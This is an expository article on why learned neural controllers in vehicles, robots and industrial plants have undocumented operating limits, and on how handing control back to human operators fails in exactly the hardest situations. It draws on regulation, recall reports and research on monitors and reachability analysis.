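# The hidden limits of learned controllers and the handover to human operators

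## What it means for a learned controller to reach its limits

A learned controller is a neural network that turns sensor readings into control actions such as steering angles, motor torques or valve settings. Engineers train it, either on recordings of someone doing the task or by trial and error, instead of writing its rules. It may then drive a car, move a robot arm or run part of a plant, usually with a person who supervises or waits in reserve. Every controller has an operating envelope, the set of conditions in which it performs acceptably. When a designer builds a controller from rules, the designer specifies much of this envelope and can write it down. A learned controller's envelope is mostly implicit because it results from training, and nobody has a list of the situations inside it. The people who must step in when the controller fails or switches itself off therefore need some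 other way to see the limit coming in time.

Some motorway autopilots stop at published limits. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate for long stretches without the driver's help. Such a system may run at up to 130 km/h, and only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The driver must be in the seat, belted and available, the weather and road must allow operation, and the data recorder must work. If any of these conditions lapses, for example because the driver leaves the seat for more than a second, the system must immediately signal the driver to take over. The manufacturer sets the system's top speed based on the distance at which the forward sensors reliably recognise a target.

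A neural network that steers from camera images can handle the same commute for months and then misjudge a scene unlike its training data, such as a trailer lying on its side across two lanes, even at a speed and in weather where it has always done well. Tesla's driver-assistance system uses neural networks to make driving decisions from camera input, according to *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the owner's manual. A companion chapter, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, lists construction zones, multi-lane turns, debris, direct sun and other difficulties, then warns that these are "only a fraction" of the possible scenarios. It adds that the car "can suddenly swerve even when driving conditions appear normal and straight-forward". The warning protects the company as well as the driver and gives no failure rate, but it amounts to an admission by Tesla that no complete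 list exists.

The two cases are more alike than they look. A lane keeping system that meets the UN regulation may also contain neural networks, for instance to find the lane markings. It differs in that people have stated the conditions under which it is meant to operate, and much depends on how well those conditions match the system's actual limits.

### Control loops and training

Every one of these machines runs a control loop. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), describes a cycle in which sensors measure the machine and its surroundings, a model selects an action, a controller computes the commands, motors carry them out, and new measurements inform the next choice. Each action changes what the sensors pick up next. If a car drifts half a metre to the left, the next camera image shows the road from there, and the network must steer from that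 view even if it is unfamiliar. The survey also distinguishes execution from training. During execution, new observations can change the next action without changing the network's parameters, the numbers that training sets. A network that runs this way does not learn from an unfamiliar scene as it encounters it.

Engineers train controllers in two main ways. In imitation learning, they record a competent driver or operator and adjust the network until its outputs resemble the recorded actions. In reinforcement learning, the network acts, often in a simulator, and a formula called the reward scores the outcome. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An early driving study, *Gradient-free Policy Architecture Search and Adaptation* (2017), shows why engineers combine demonstrations with rewards. A policy (another word for a learned controller) that copies demonstrations can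 drive badly when the location, weather or light differs from that in the demonstrations. The study therefore adapted a policy trained on demonstrations to new conditions, using a search guided only by a reward for not crashing and for staying within any lane lines.

Each method leaves a different gap. Imitation prepares a network for the situations its demonstrators encountered, while trial and error prepares it for what the simulator contains and the reward measures. A policy could get the maximum score under that two-part reward while ignoring a red light at an empty crossroads.

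A learned controller can also remain competent somewhat beyond its training data. In *Imitation Learning for Vision-based Lane Keeping Assistance* (2017), researchers suddenly turned a simulated car out of line with the road. The network steered it back, although as far as they knew the training data contained no such correction. The same experiment shows that a controller's limits depend on what counts as acceptable performance. An optimal driver was only about 1.1 times as comfortable as the network when measured by acceleration, but almost five times as comfortable when measured by jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

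### The domain that makers declare

Vehicle makers do state one kind of limit, the operational design domain. Draft United Nations guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* defines it as the conditions in which a driving feature is designed to operate. International rules increasingly rely on it. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of a draft UN framework for automated driving, lists what a manufacturer must describe: geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and other traffic. The draft sets no numerical performance requirements. The rules, which the UN's vehicle forum adopted in June, require automated driving to be at least as good as a competent human driver's (UN News, 2026). A further draft, Regulation 185, will count as adopted six months after its notification of 30 July 2026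 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object (United Nations, 2026).

A domain in this sense lists the places and conditions in which the makers intended the car to drive, but not how well it drives in each. The computing paper *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) calls the term loosely defined and makes it more precise by pairing every context *c* with the utility *u* that the system delivers there. In its example, a wireless network carries up to 30 packets a second when interference is between 0 and −10 dB, and 10 at −30 dB.

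The same idea makes the gap in vehicle domains easy to state. Let D be the set of contexts that the maker declares. Let K be the set in which performance reaches some minimum:

K = { c : u(c) ≥ u_min }

The maker chooses D, the contexts in which the controller is permitted to operate, while design and training determine K, the contexts it can handle. Contexts in K but outside D are unused ability and do no harm. The problem is contexts in D but outside K, where the controller is permitted to operate but cannot cope. An engineer can find K for the wireless network by turning up the interference and counting packets. This method doesn't work for "urban road, daylight, dry, under 50 km/h" because that description covers far too many different scenes.

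Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, ran into this gap in 2026. The company had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* (CBS News) reports that the company recalled thousands of cars in June after several had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway work zones. The corrective steps did not solve the problem. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and that the state's motor vehicle department restricted the company's freeway driving on 11 November. A closed lane is arguably inside the domain, because it is part of a freeway, or outside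 it, because it is closed. Either way, the car had to detect the closure, and it did not respond correctly, whichever part of the software was at fault.

Regulation 157 requires a lane keeping system to recognise all situations in which it needs to return control to the driver, and requires the manufacturer to declare the types of situation beforehand. Recognising every such situation is demanding for a learned component, and the regulation is not evidence that any system can do it.

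Some engineers now describe what an automated vehicle can do separately from where it drives. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) lists 21 driving behaviours, including lane changes, unprotected left turns and docking, and three domains: highways, urban roads and "hubs" (facilities with their own traffic rules). Hubs have the highest concentration of behaviours for handling failures, and almost no published benchmarks test driving there.

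### Four things that can happen at the limit

The mildest outcome is an announced handover, in which the automation alerts a person to take control and keeps working until the person does. SAE International's *J3016* (2016), the engineering standard that sorts automated driving into levels, treats driving as a separate function from responding to a failure or to the end of the domain. A Level 3 system can therefore do all the driving within its domain and still be unable to respond safely to every failure on its own, so it issues a request to a user who has agreed to be ready. Under Regulation 157, the request starts with a light and a sound or vibration, and it must escalate within four seconds.

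In an abrupt disengagement, the automation stops, and the person learns of this at the moment they have to take over. Tesla warns in the *Limitations and Warnings* chapter of its manual that its adaptive cruise control "can cancel unexpectedly at any time for unforeseen reasons". A driver who misses the signal may still believe the car is controlling its speed, an error known as mode confusion.

Designers can also leave the person out, at least at first, and have the machine switch automatically to a backup controller that is simpler and better understood than the network. The lane keeping rules include such a fallback. If the driver does not respond, the car turns on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, aiming to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s². After a severe failure, it may begin stopping immediately. An aircraft cannot stop in midair, so its backup controller has to keep it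 flying.

In a silent failure, the automation keeps acting wrongly and gives no warning. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial control rooms, described how good control can produce this. An automatic controller pushes back against every disturbance, so it can "camouflage" a developing fault until the trend is beyond control. Human performance tends to degrade gradually, which people often count as a virtue, but Bainbridge thought this a poor model for machines because gradual decline is hard to notice. She wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously". A fault in Waymo's robotaxis looks like a silent failure. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the company filed two more recalls in November, one of them because its cars may enter a closed lane and keep driving in it. Waymo reported no collisions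 or injuries from this fault.

A single event can involve more than one of these. For example, a controller may act wrongly for half a minute without any sign, then disengage and leave the driver with a situation it has made worse.

### Whether a warning comes in time

Silent failures are the reason engineers build runtime monitors, programs that watch a controller as it works, compute a score for how badly things seem to be going, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. For an alarm to help a person avert a failure, it has to satisfy a simple inequality:

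lead time > delivery delay + takeover time + correction time

Lead time is the time between the alarm and the failure it warns of. Delivery delay is the time the signal takes to reach the person in a form they can perceive. Takeover time is the time the person then needs to regain control, and correction time is the time the car, robot or plant needs to respond to the right action. A monitor may detect every failure and still be useless to an operator if the lead time is shorter than the other three times combined.

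Under the lane keeping rules, the automatic stop may normally begin no earlier than ten seconds after the takeover request. At 130 km/h the car travels about 360 metres in that time, and braking at 4 m/s² takes another 160. When the system knows of an event in advance, such as the motorway exit, it must make the request early enough for the car to stop first if the driver never responds. At a steady 130 km/h that means more than half a kilometre ahead, and a map can give that much warning. For an unplanned event, the system can make the request only when it detects the event. If the sensors detect a fallen load 200 metres ahead, the car will reach it in five and a half seconds at the same speed. Braking at 5 m/s² can still stop the car in about 130 metres, but a driver who needs ten seconds to respond cannot help, so the system has to keep driving during the request and deal with the load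 itself.

Bainbridge also classified industrial failures by how much time they leave the operator. If a process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, manual shutdown is enough. If it can fail within a few seconds and without warning, it needs a reliable automatic response. She concluded that if no such response can be built and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built. For failures between these extremes, thoroughly practised responses can give the operator more time. Operators taking over in a control room also need time to understand the state of the process. Bainbridge noted that those who ran plants manually might come in 15 to 30 minutes before they were due to take over, to get a feel for what the process was doing.

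Takeover times, which researchers have measured mostly in driving studies, vary from person to person, and lead times vary from failure to failure. Even when the average lead time is longer than the average takeover time, the warning can therefore come too late in many cases.

### False alarms and missed failures

A monitor can raise a false alarm in a run that would have ended well, or miss a failure by raising no alarm before it. Researchers usually count both errors over rollouts, which are complete runs of a controller on a task. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts in which the monitor raised an alarm, and the miss rate is the share of failed rollouts in which it raised none. Under these definitions, an alarm half a second before a crash counts as a detection, even though it comes too late for the driver to use.

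Lowering the threshold catches more failures and, where the score climbs gradually, catches them sooner. It also produces more false alarms, which can far outnumber the true ones when failures are rare. Suppose a controller fails on one trip in a thousand, and a monitor catches 95% of failures while raising a false alarm on 5% of good trips. Over a thousand trips it will give about 50 false alarms and one true one. Few people would keep responding promptly after that many false alarms. Bainbridge made a related point about control rooms, where "a proliferation of flashing red lights will confuse rather than help".

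False alarms are also hard to count in service. If a driver takes over after an alarm and nothing happens, nobody learns whether the car would have driven safely without help. In a laboratory, researchers can let a robot continue after an alarm and see whether it fails, which is one reason so many tests of monitors use robot arms and simulators.

The rest of the evidence comes from machines that operate at very different speeds. Learned controllers have been tested in working cooling plants and power grids. For aircraft, the evidence comes from accident investigations. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) also cites major accidents in power grid operations and oil drilling in which automation had left people poorly placed to intervene. Most of this older accident evidence concerns conventional automation, so it is more relevant to the human side of the handover than to neural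 networks.

Most research on how humans take over from automation concerns road vehicles, for practical reasons. Level 3 driving relies on a person who must respond within seconds, any licensed driver can take part in a simulator study, and Regulation 157 requires cars to record interactions between the system and the driver. The resulting data describe ordinary motorists with little training in supervising automation. A plant operator may have had years of such training and often has minutes to act, so takeover times from a driving simulator cannot be applied to a control room without further evidence.

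## Why the limits of a learned controller are not written down

Nobody can look up a learned controller's limits because no step of training computes them. In imitation learning, training only makes the network's average error small over N recorded situations s. A loss ℓ scores how far its action π(s) is from the demonstrator's action a:

minimise (1/N) Σ ℓ(π(sᵢ), aᵢ)

Training produces a set of parameters and one measure of performance, the average over the recorded examples. That average can be excellent even if the network fails on every example of something rare. If one recorded frame in 10,000 shows a closed lane, getting all of those frames wrong lowers the network's accuracy by only a hundredth of a percentage point. A situation absent from the recordings doesn't affect the average at all, so the network's output there is a by-product of fitting it to other situations. In reinforcement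 learning, an average reward can hide rare failures in the same way.

Engineers also test the network on recordings they kept out of training. This test is informative only if future situations resemble the recorded ones, and the controller's own actions can lead to situations that do not.

### How small errors accumulate

Suppose a controller departs from the demonstrator's action with probability ε in situations the demonstrator visited, and the task takes T steps. If no error led to others, the controller would make εT errors on average. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates an earlier theorem by Ross and Bagnell showing that the average can reach εT². The first mistake may take the controller somewhere the demonstrator never went, where ε no longer applies, and in the worst case it errs at every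 remaining step. That first mistake has a probability of about ε at each of the T steps and can lead to up to T errors, which gives εT². Since a run of T steps cannot contain more than T errors, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) writes the bound as min{T, εT²}.

A controller that makes ten decisions a second, with an error rate of one in 10,000, makes 600 decisions in a minute. Isolated errors would average 0.06 per minute, while the quadratic bound is 36. Over ten minutes, or 6,000 decisions, the average would be 0.6 errors and the bound 3,600.

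This bound describes the worst case, which some tasks do reach. Much depends on whether a competent driver could recover from a mistake. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, a procedure in which the partly trained controller acts, the demonstrator supplies the right action for each situation it reaches, and the engineers retrain it on the enlarged set of examples. The extra cost is then about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations that the controller itself reaches and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. On a wide, empty road, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. Beside a cliff, u may be as large as T, and the advantage disappears. Trial and error avoids the mismatch between the situations seen in training and those met in use, because the network trains on the situations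 that its own actions produce.

Part of the quadratic growth also came from the way researchers scored errors. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses training with the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises a network for giving the demonstrator's action a low probability. The analysis assumes that the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, and that one network serves every step and can represent the demonstrator's behaviour. Under these assumptions, the bound grows only linearly with T, and does not grow at all if the total reward at stake stays fixed. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make imitation worse.

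These guarantees do not generally carry over to continuous actions such as steering angles and motor torques. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) note that the guarantees require estimating the demonstrator's choices in a very strict sense, which is feasible for chess moves but not for continuous actions. They prove that error can then grow exponentially with T, even if the plant is stable, meaning that disturbances die away by themselves. Their proof uses two plants, each with its own demonstrator, and too little data to tell which plant the controller will run. Each demonstrator's behaviour stabilises its own plant and destabilises the other. Doing nothing would be safe on both plants but would imitate neither demonstrator, so any smooth controller that imitates well lets small errors grow on one of the plants. In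 a simulation of such a plant, random inputs and no input at all eventually did better than every learned controller.

The walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiment also had continuous actions, and it coped with longer tasks, so the exponential result does not mean that error will grow exponentially in every robot. But Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the plant may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out such growth.

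Changing the data or the form of the actions helps. Demonstrations that spread widely around the ideal path give the network examples of recovery. Engineers can also have the network commit to several actions at a time, which is called action chunking. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies, because altering the learning procedure does not avoid the exponential growth in error. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) show that the worst-case error of a controller that chooses one action at a time can grow as 2^T over T steps. For a controller that commits to k actions at a time and predicts all of them well, the growth is at most about (k+1)^(T/k). With 20 steps and k = 5, the factor falls from about a million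 to 1,296.

Lazzati and colleagues attribute this gain mostly to the use of older observations, made when the robot had drifted less from the demonstrator's path. On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks, single-action controllers succeeded in 68.9% of attempts, chunking controllers in 89.2%, and controllers that chose each action from an older observation in 94.0%. On a harder task, hanging up a tool, chunking raised success from 28.0% to 75.2%. The best controllers still failed in a quarter of attempts at this task, even though they had demonstrations of it.

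### The edge of the data is not the edge of competence

If a network were competent exactly where it had data, a description of the recordings would serve as its operating envelope. Many monitors rest on this idea and look for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, separate the region that the training data represent from what they call the model's scope, the set of inputs on which the network is right:

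scope of f = { x : f(x) = the correct answer for x }

A network that sorts small photographs into ten categories illustrates the difference between an unfamiliar input and a wrong answer. It is right on 93.7% of ordinary test images. Doubling the brightness lowers its accuracy to 80.4%, tripling it to 55.2%, and quadrupling it to 37.9%. The decline is gradual, with no clear point at which the images become unfamiliar. A monitor that rejected every image at double brightness would discard about four correct answers for each error it caught. The network also gets 6.3% of the ordinary images wrong, and a monitor that looks only for novelty would miss all of those errors.

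A learned controller can be competent beyond its training data, as the lane-keeping network was when it straightened a misaligned car without having practised it. Errors on familiar-looking inputs are more dangerous because there is no visible reason to suspect them. Novelty is also hard to define for images. Guérin and colleagues cite a finding that even ordinary test images almost never fall within the range of the training images, so by a strict standard nearly every camera frame is new.

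*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) also points to a theoretical obstacle, citing a proof that in several settings no method can reliably learn to detect out-of-distribution inputs from examples. The paper instead designs the control software to tolerate perception errors up to a stated size. The monitor has to predict when the error will exceed that size, which is a narrower task than recognising everything unfamiliar. This gives engineers one limit they can write down, but it describes the network's error rather than the weather or the road.

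### Why a network can be confident far from its data

A network that classifies inputs usually reports a confidence with each answer. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the obvious plan of calling a person when confidence is low can fail badly for a very common type of network. A ReLU is a unit that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of these units divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input, plus a constant.

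Take almost any input and multiply it by a larger and larger number α. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the input eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on each score follows a straight line, and the class with the steepest line pulls ahead by an ever larger margin. The standard formula converts scores into confidence:

confidence in class k = exp(f_k) / Σ_r exp(f_r)

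With two classes, a score lead of 2 gives a confidence of 88%, and a lead of 20 gives more than 99.9999%. This confidence comes only from the input's distance, with no training data nearby to support it. The theorem requires only that no two classes have identical slopes in a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. Dividing all scores by a constant, the common remedy, does not help because the lead still grows without limit as the distance increases.

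They tested this by scaling up images of random noise until the network reported 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on photographs of objects. They then trained networks to give low confidence on noise. This raised the factor for digits to about 3 × 10¹⁵, but it stayed at 9.9 for a network trained on 100 kinds of object.

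Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to camera images. Hein and colleagues' measurements on real images are less extreme, but they still show that confidence is a poor alarm. Their ten-category object classifier had an average confidence of 95% on its own test images and 80% on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its categories. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the test images would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers. CVPR Daily, a conference magazine, concluded that a classifier's confidence cannot be used to trigger human intervention.

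The problem depends on the architecture. Hein and colleagues also show that radial basis function networks, which measure how close an input is to stored examples, spread their confidence evenly over all classes when an input is far from the training data. Many recent robot policies use transformers, whose attention layers fall outside the theorem, so their behaviour far from the data needs separate study. A network that outputs only a steering angle gives no confidence score to check, so an output of three degrees looks the same whether the road is familiar or unlike anything in its training.

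### Failure belongs to the controller and the plant together

Even a complete list of a network's errors would not give its operating envelope, because the effect of an error depends on where it takes the machine, which in turn depends on the machine's speed, steering and surroundings. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, point out that the same prediction error can be harmless to a fast drone in an empty hallway and catastrophic near a wall.

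The backward reachable set captures this. Let x be the state of the machine, such as its position and heading, and let U be the set of unsafe states. For a controller π and a time horizon T,

B = { x : starting from x under π, the machine enters U within time T }

Chakraborty and Bansal call this the backward reachable tube because it includes entry at any moment up to T. Every state outside B is safe over that horizon, so B is a map of the controller's limits, which training does not provide.

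The researchers analysed a simulated Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second. A network uses a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline, and a simple formula turns the estimates into steering commands. States 10 metres or more from the centreline count as unsafe. The researchers laid a grid of 101 × 101 × 101 points over position across the runway, position along it, and heading. At each point, they rendered the camera image in a flight simulator and recorded the resulting steering command. They then worked backwards from the unsafe states to find every state from which those commands lead off the runway. To separate the network's failures from the aircraft's own limits, they repeated the calculation with perfect position estimates.

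One cluster of failures appeared where the aircraft started 110 metres along the runway, to the right of the centreline and pointing away from it. The network responded to a marking at the side of the runway as if it were the centreline. The aircraft taxied correctly when the researchers covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch in the image, and also at night, when the marking was too dark to see. Eighty metres further along, near the left edge, the aircraft left the runway at night because the centreline was too dim, but it taxied correctly in the morning. Limiting the declared domain to daylight would therefore have excluded safe cases and admitted dangerous ones. Random simulation needed 145 runs on average to produce the marking failure once.

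In a second study, on a wheeled robot navigating simulated offices, the network steered into one wall but not others. Recolouring that wall to match another corrected the network's output. The robot also drove at a glass door when it could see the floor through it, and at gaps too narrow for its body. A person listing the robot's limits might think of glass doors, but would probably not think of the colour of one wall.

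*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) addresses the taxiing task and uses the failures it finds to retrain the controller and train a monitor that triggers a backup controller. Such maps hold for the environment the simulator renders, here one runway at one airport, and are only approximate between grid points.

### Where exact methods stop scaling

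The aircraft's map took about 6.5 hours to compute, while simulating a run from every grid point would have taken an estimated 67.5 days. The office robot has five state variables instead of three, and its map took 6.5 days even on a coarser grid of 24 million points. Nearly all of that time was spent rendering images and running the network. A machine with six state variables would need about a trillion points at the aircraft's resolution, which would take roughly 700 years at the speed of the office study. Every other car in a traffic scene adds several more variables. Chakraborty and Bansal suggest replacing the grid with samples and a trained approximation, which scales better but gives engineers another learned component to verify.

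Lyapunov methods can prove that a region of states lies inside the operating envelope. An engineer looks for a function L of the state, comparable to energy, that is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else, and that falls at every step under the controller. If L falls throughout the region where L(x) ≤ c, every run that starts in this region stays in it and settles at the desired state. States outside the region may also be safe, but the proof does not cover them.

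The proof has to cover every state in the region and needs equations for both the plant and the controller. This is practical for a small network that reads a few measured quantities, but the computation required grows steeply with the number of state variables and the size of the network. If the controller uses a camera, the necessary equations aren't available, because nobody has a formula for the image that a given state will produce. Chakraborty and Bansal add that it is hard even to define which arrays of pixel values are possible photographs.

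A map of the envelope also goes out of date when the plant changes. Gao and colleagues give the example of a motion that is within one robot arm's reach but not another's. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes plants where equipment gradually loses efficiency and owners add components, so engineers may have to update the simulator and retrain the controller repeatedly.

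### Mapping the boundary by search

Engineers who cannot examine every state can test a controller under selected conditions and concentrate on those near the boundary. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to decide whether a trained controller should run an industrial process at all. The tests used a simulated paper mill and the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. The study's map has stress variables as its axes instead of the machine's state. These variables are sensor noise, delay and drift for the paper mill, and 21 standard disturbances, noise and sticking valves for the chemical plant.

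Each simulated run receives a score between good and bad performance:

score = 1 − (0.5 × violation rate + 0.3 × tail risk + 0.2 × recovery time)

Tail risk reflects the worst 5% of outcomes, and recovery time is measured as a fraction of the run's length. A score below 0.8 counts as a failure. After 50 initial runs, a statistical model predicts the score for untested conditions and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The search then favours conditions that have a predicted score close to 0.8, have high uncertainty, and are likely to occur in service. The search needed an average of 152 runs per controller, against 185 for an established boundary-search method and 320 for a method based on an ensemble of networks.

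A small network uses the search results to estimate the risk that the controller fails in more than 5% of service conditions. The procedure adds a safety margin, set by conformal prediction from 500 other controllers. It approves the controller if the estimate plus the margin is at most 5%, and rejects it if the estimate alone exceeds 5%. Otherwise it abstains, and a conventional controller runs the plant.

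Of the controllers the procedure approved, 4.4% were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the ensemble method, the best baseline in the main comparison. The procedure also reached a definite decision in 88.6% of cases, compared with 79.8% for the ensemble method. Part of its safety advantage arises because the methods abstain at different rates. When Jang and colleagues adjusted all methods to decide in 85% of cases, 4.8% of their procedure's approvals were unsafe, compared with 7.2% for the established boundary search. Much of the procedure's safety comes from abstaining, since its rate of unsafe approvals rose to 16.4% without that option.

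The formal guarantee is weaker than these results. It ensures only that at most 10% of all assessed controllers are both unsafe and approved. If the procedure approved half of them, up to a fifth of the approved ones could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee also holds only for an assumed mix of 70% normal and 30% stressful conditions. When actual conditions departed from this mix by 10%, unsafe approvals rose to 7.2%, and at 30% they reached 19.4%. Regular recalibration reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%. The statistical model can handle roughly five to ten stress variables, which people have to choose, so the assessment misses any hazard they didn't think to vary.

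Jang and colleagues ran all of these tests in simulation, and a controller can perform differently on real equipment. For Lademann and colleagues' heating network, engineers calibrated the simulator with plant data, but over two days it still differed from the measured energy totals by 6% for electricity and 5% for gas. The learned controller ran the real network stably but performed much worse than the simulator had predicted.

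## Why control is handed back in the hardest situations

When a controller reaches a limit that nobody has mapped, designers usually rely on a person to take over. Bainbridge saw a contradiction in this. Designers automate a process partly because they consider the operator unreliable, yet they leave the operator the tasks they "cannot think how to automate". The operator can end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support for doing them.

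When an operator has to take over, Bainbridge reasoned, something is probably already wrong with the process, and controlling it will take unusual actions. The operator therefore needs to be more skilled and less busy than average. Written procedures cannot cover every event, so plants count on operators to fill the gaps. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then expect them to supply the intelligence. Simulator training has a similar limit because nobody can simulate an unknown fault.

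A person who takes over may also be unable to tell a fault in the automation from their own mistake. *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017) describes a cruise ship whose captain and staff captain entered the wrong sea state into its automatic navigation system, then widened the steering limit to silence alarms. The second mate took over the watch without knowing the settings. When he saw the ship turning too far, he switched to manual steering, as operators are advised to do. His corrections made the swings larger until the ship heeled 24 degrees, injuring 298 people.

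Strauch, a retired accident investigator, concluded that Bainbridge's ironies remained unresolved, although accidents had become rarer. In 1983, two or three major airline accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States. When he wrote, the country's most recent fatal jet airliner accident was in 2013. He credited better procedures, oversight, training and equipment, including systems that warn pilots of terrain, storms and other aircraft early enough to avoid them. But pilots still have to intervene when the automation fails or meets something it cannot handle, and Strauch thought this would challenge even a fully proficient operator.

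Endsley applies the argument to AI in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*. The designer of a conventional system has at least some idea which tasks remain for the operator. Endsley writes that even the developers of a learned system may not know its limitations, and that the users, who are generally different people, know less. She also restates her "automation conundrum", that as automation becomes more extensive and reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to notice critical information and be able to take over. The conundrum concerns automation's effect on people, but handovers would be unusually difficult even for someone automation had not affected.

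### A selection effect

Suppose 1% of situations are hard and the rest are easy. The controller hands over 50% of the hard situations and 0.1% of the easy ones. A person fails in 10% of hard situations and 0.1% of easy ones, whether or not the controller was in charge beforehand.

A million situations then include 10,000 hard ones. A person handling all million would fail in 1,000 of the hard situations and 990 of the easy ones, or 0.2% overall. The controller hands over 5,000 hard situations and 990 easy ones. The person fails in 500 of the hard ones and about one of the easy ones, which is 501 failures in 5,990 handovers, or 8.4%. The person is as capable as before, but the failure rate is 42 times higher because the controller handles nearly all the easy situations.

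Reliability engineers derived the general rule while studying pairs of safety systems. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, say it is untenable to assume, as designers had hoped, that two separately built programs will fail independently. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure*, explain why, using a nuclear reactor's two-channel protection system. Some demands on the system require more working equipment than others, so they are more likely to defeat either channel. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, extended this reasoning to a person and a machine both looking for signs of cancer in breast X-rays.

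The same algebra works for handovers. Let fᵢ be the share of situations of type i, mᵢ the probability that the controller hands one over, and hᵢ the probability that the person fails in it. M and H are the averages of m and h over all situations. Then

P(handover and failure) = Σ fᵢ mᵢ hᵢ = M × H + cov(m, h)

and dividing by the handover rate M gives

P(failure, given a handover) = H + cov(m, h) / M

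The covariance is positive if the situations that the controller tends to hand over are also those in which people tend to fail. In the example, it is about 0.00049. Dividing this by the handover rate of 0.00599 gives 8.2 percentage points, which are added to the average human failure rate of 0.2%. If how difficult a situation is for the controller is unrelated to how difficult it is for people, the covariance is zero and there is no selection effect. The same is true if all situations are equally difficult for the controller, or all are equally difficult for people.

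The table shows what happens between these extremes as the overlap varies, assuming that 1% of situations are hard for the controller and 1% are hard for the person.

| Share of the controller's hard situations that are also hard for the person | Person's failure rate among handovers |
|---|---|
| 100% | 8.4% |
| 50% | 4.2% |
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 1% (unrelated) | 0.2% |
| 0% | 0.1% |

An overlap of one in ten raises the failure rate almost fivefold. With no overlap, the person does better on handovers than on average.

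Engineers often know only an average failure rate. Bishop and colleagues find the worst case by assigning as many failures as possible to the type of situation that the other channel handles worst. In the original example, the person then fails only in hard situations, and 17% of handovers fail. A driver's good overall record is therefore weak evidence of how well the driver will do when the car hands back control.

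Handovers can have a high failure rate even when automation has not made things worse. If engineers improved the controller to handle all the easy situations itself, the person's failure rate would rise from 8.4% to 10%, even though the person would fail one fewer time. Whether the combination is safer than a person alone depends largely on how the controller performs in the hard situations it keeps. A person alone would fail 1,990 times, compared with 501 times after handovers. If the controller failed silently in 30% of the 5,000 hard situations it kept, those 1,500 failures would cancel the benefit.

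The formula assumes that the controller does not change the person's chance of failing in a given situation. Strigini and colleagues doubted the corresponding assumption for X-ray readers because the machine's prompts might influence them. They preferred to estimate the readers' failure rates separately for cases where the machine succeeded and cases where it failed. Loss of manual skill and lapses of vigilance would add to the selection effect.

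### Causes of shared difficulty

Some conditions impair the automation and the human operator at once. Heavy rain can obscure the road for both the camera and the driver. If the automation and the cockpit displays depend on the same sensors, losing those sensors affects both, as when ice blocked the airspeed probes of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. A shared cause can also trigger requests for help from many vehicles at once. Endsley cites a National Academies report on how an AI system's blind spots, human behaviour and the environment can combine, and says that tests of people and AI together should focus on such cases.

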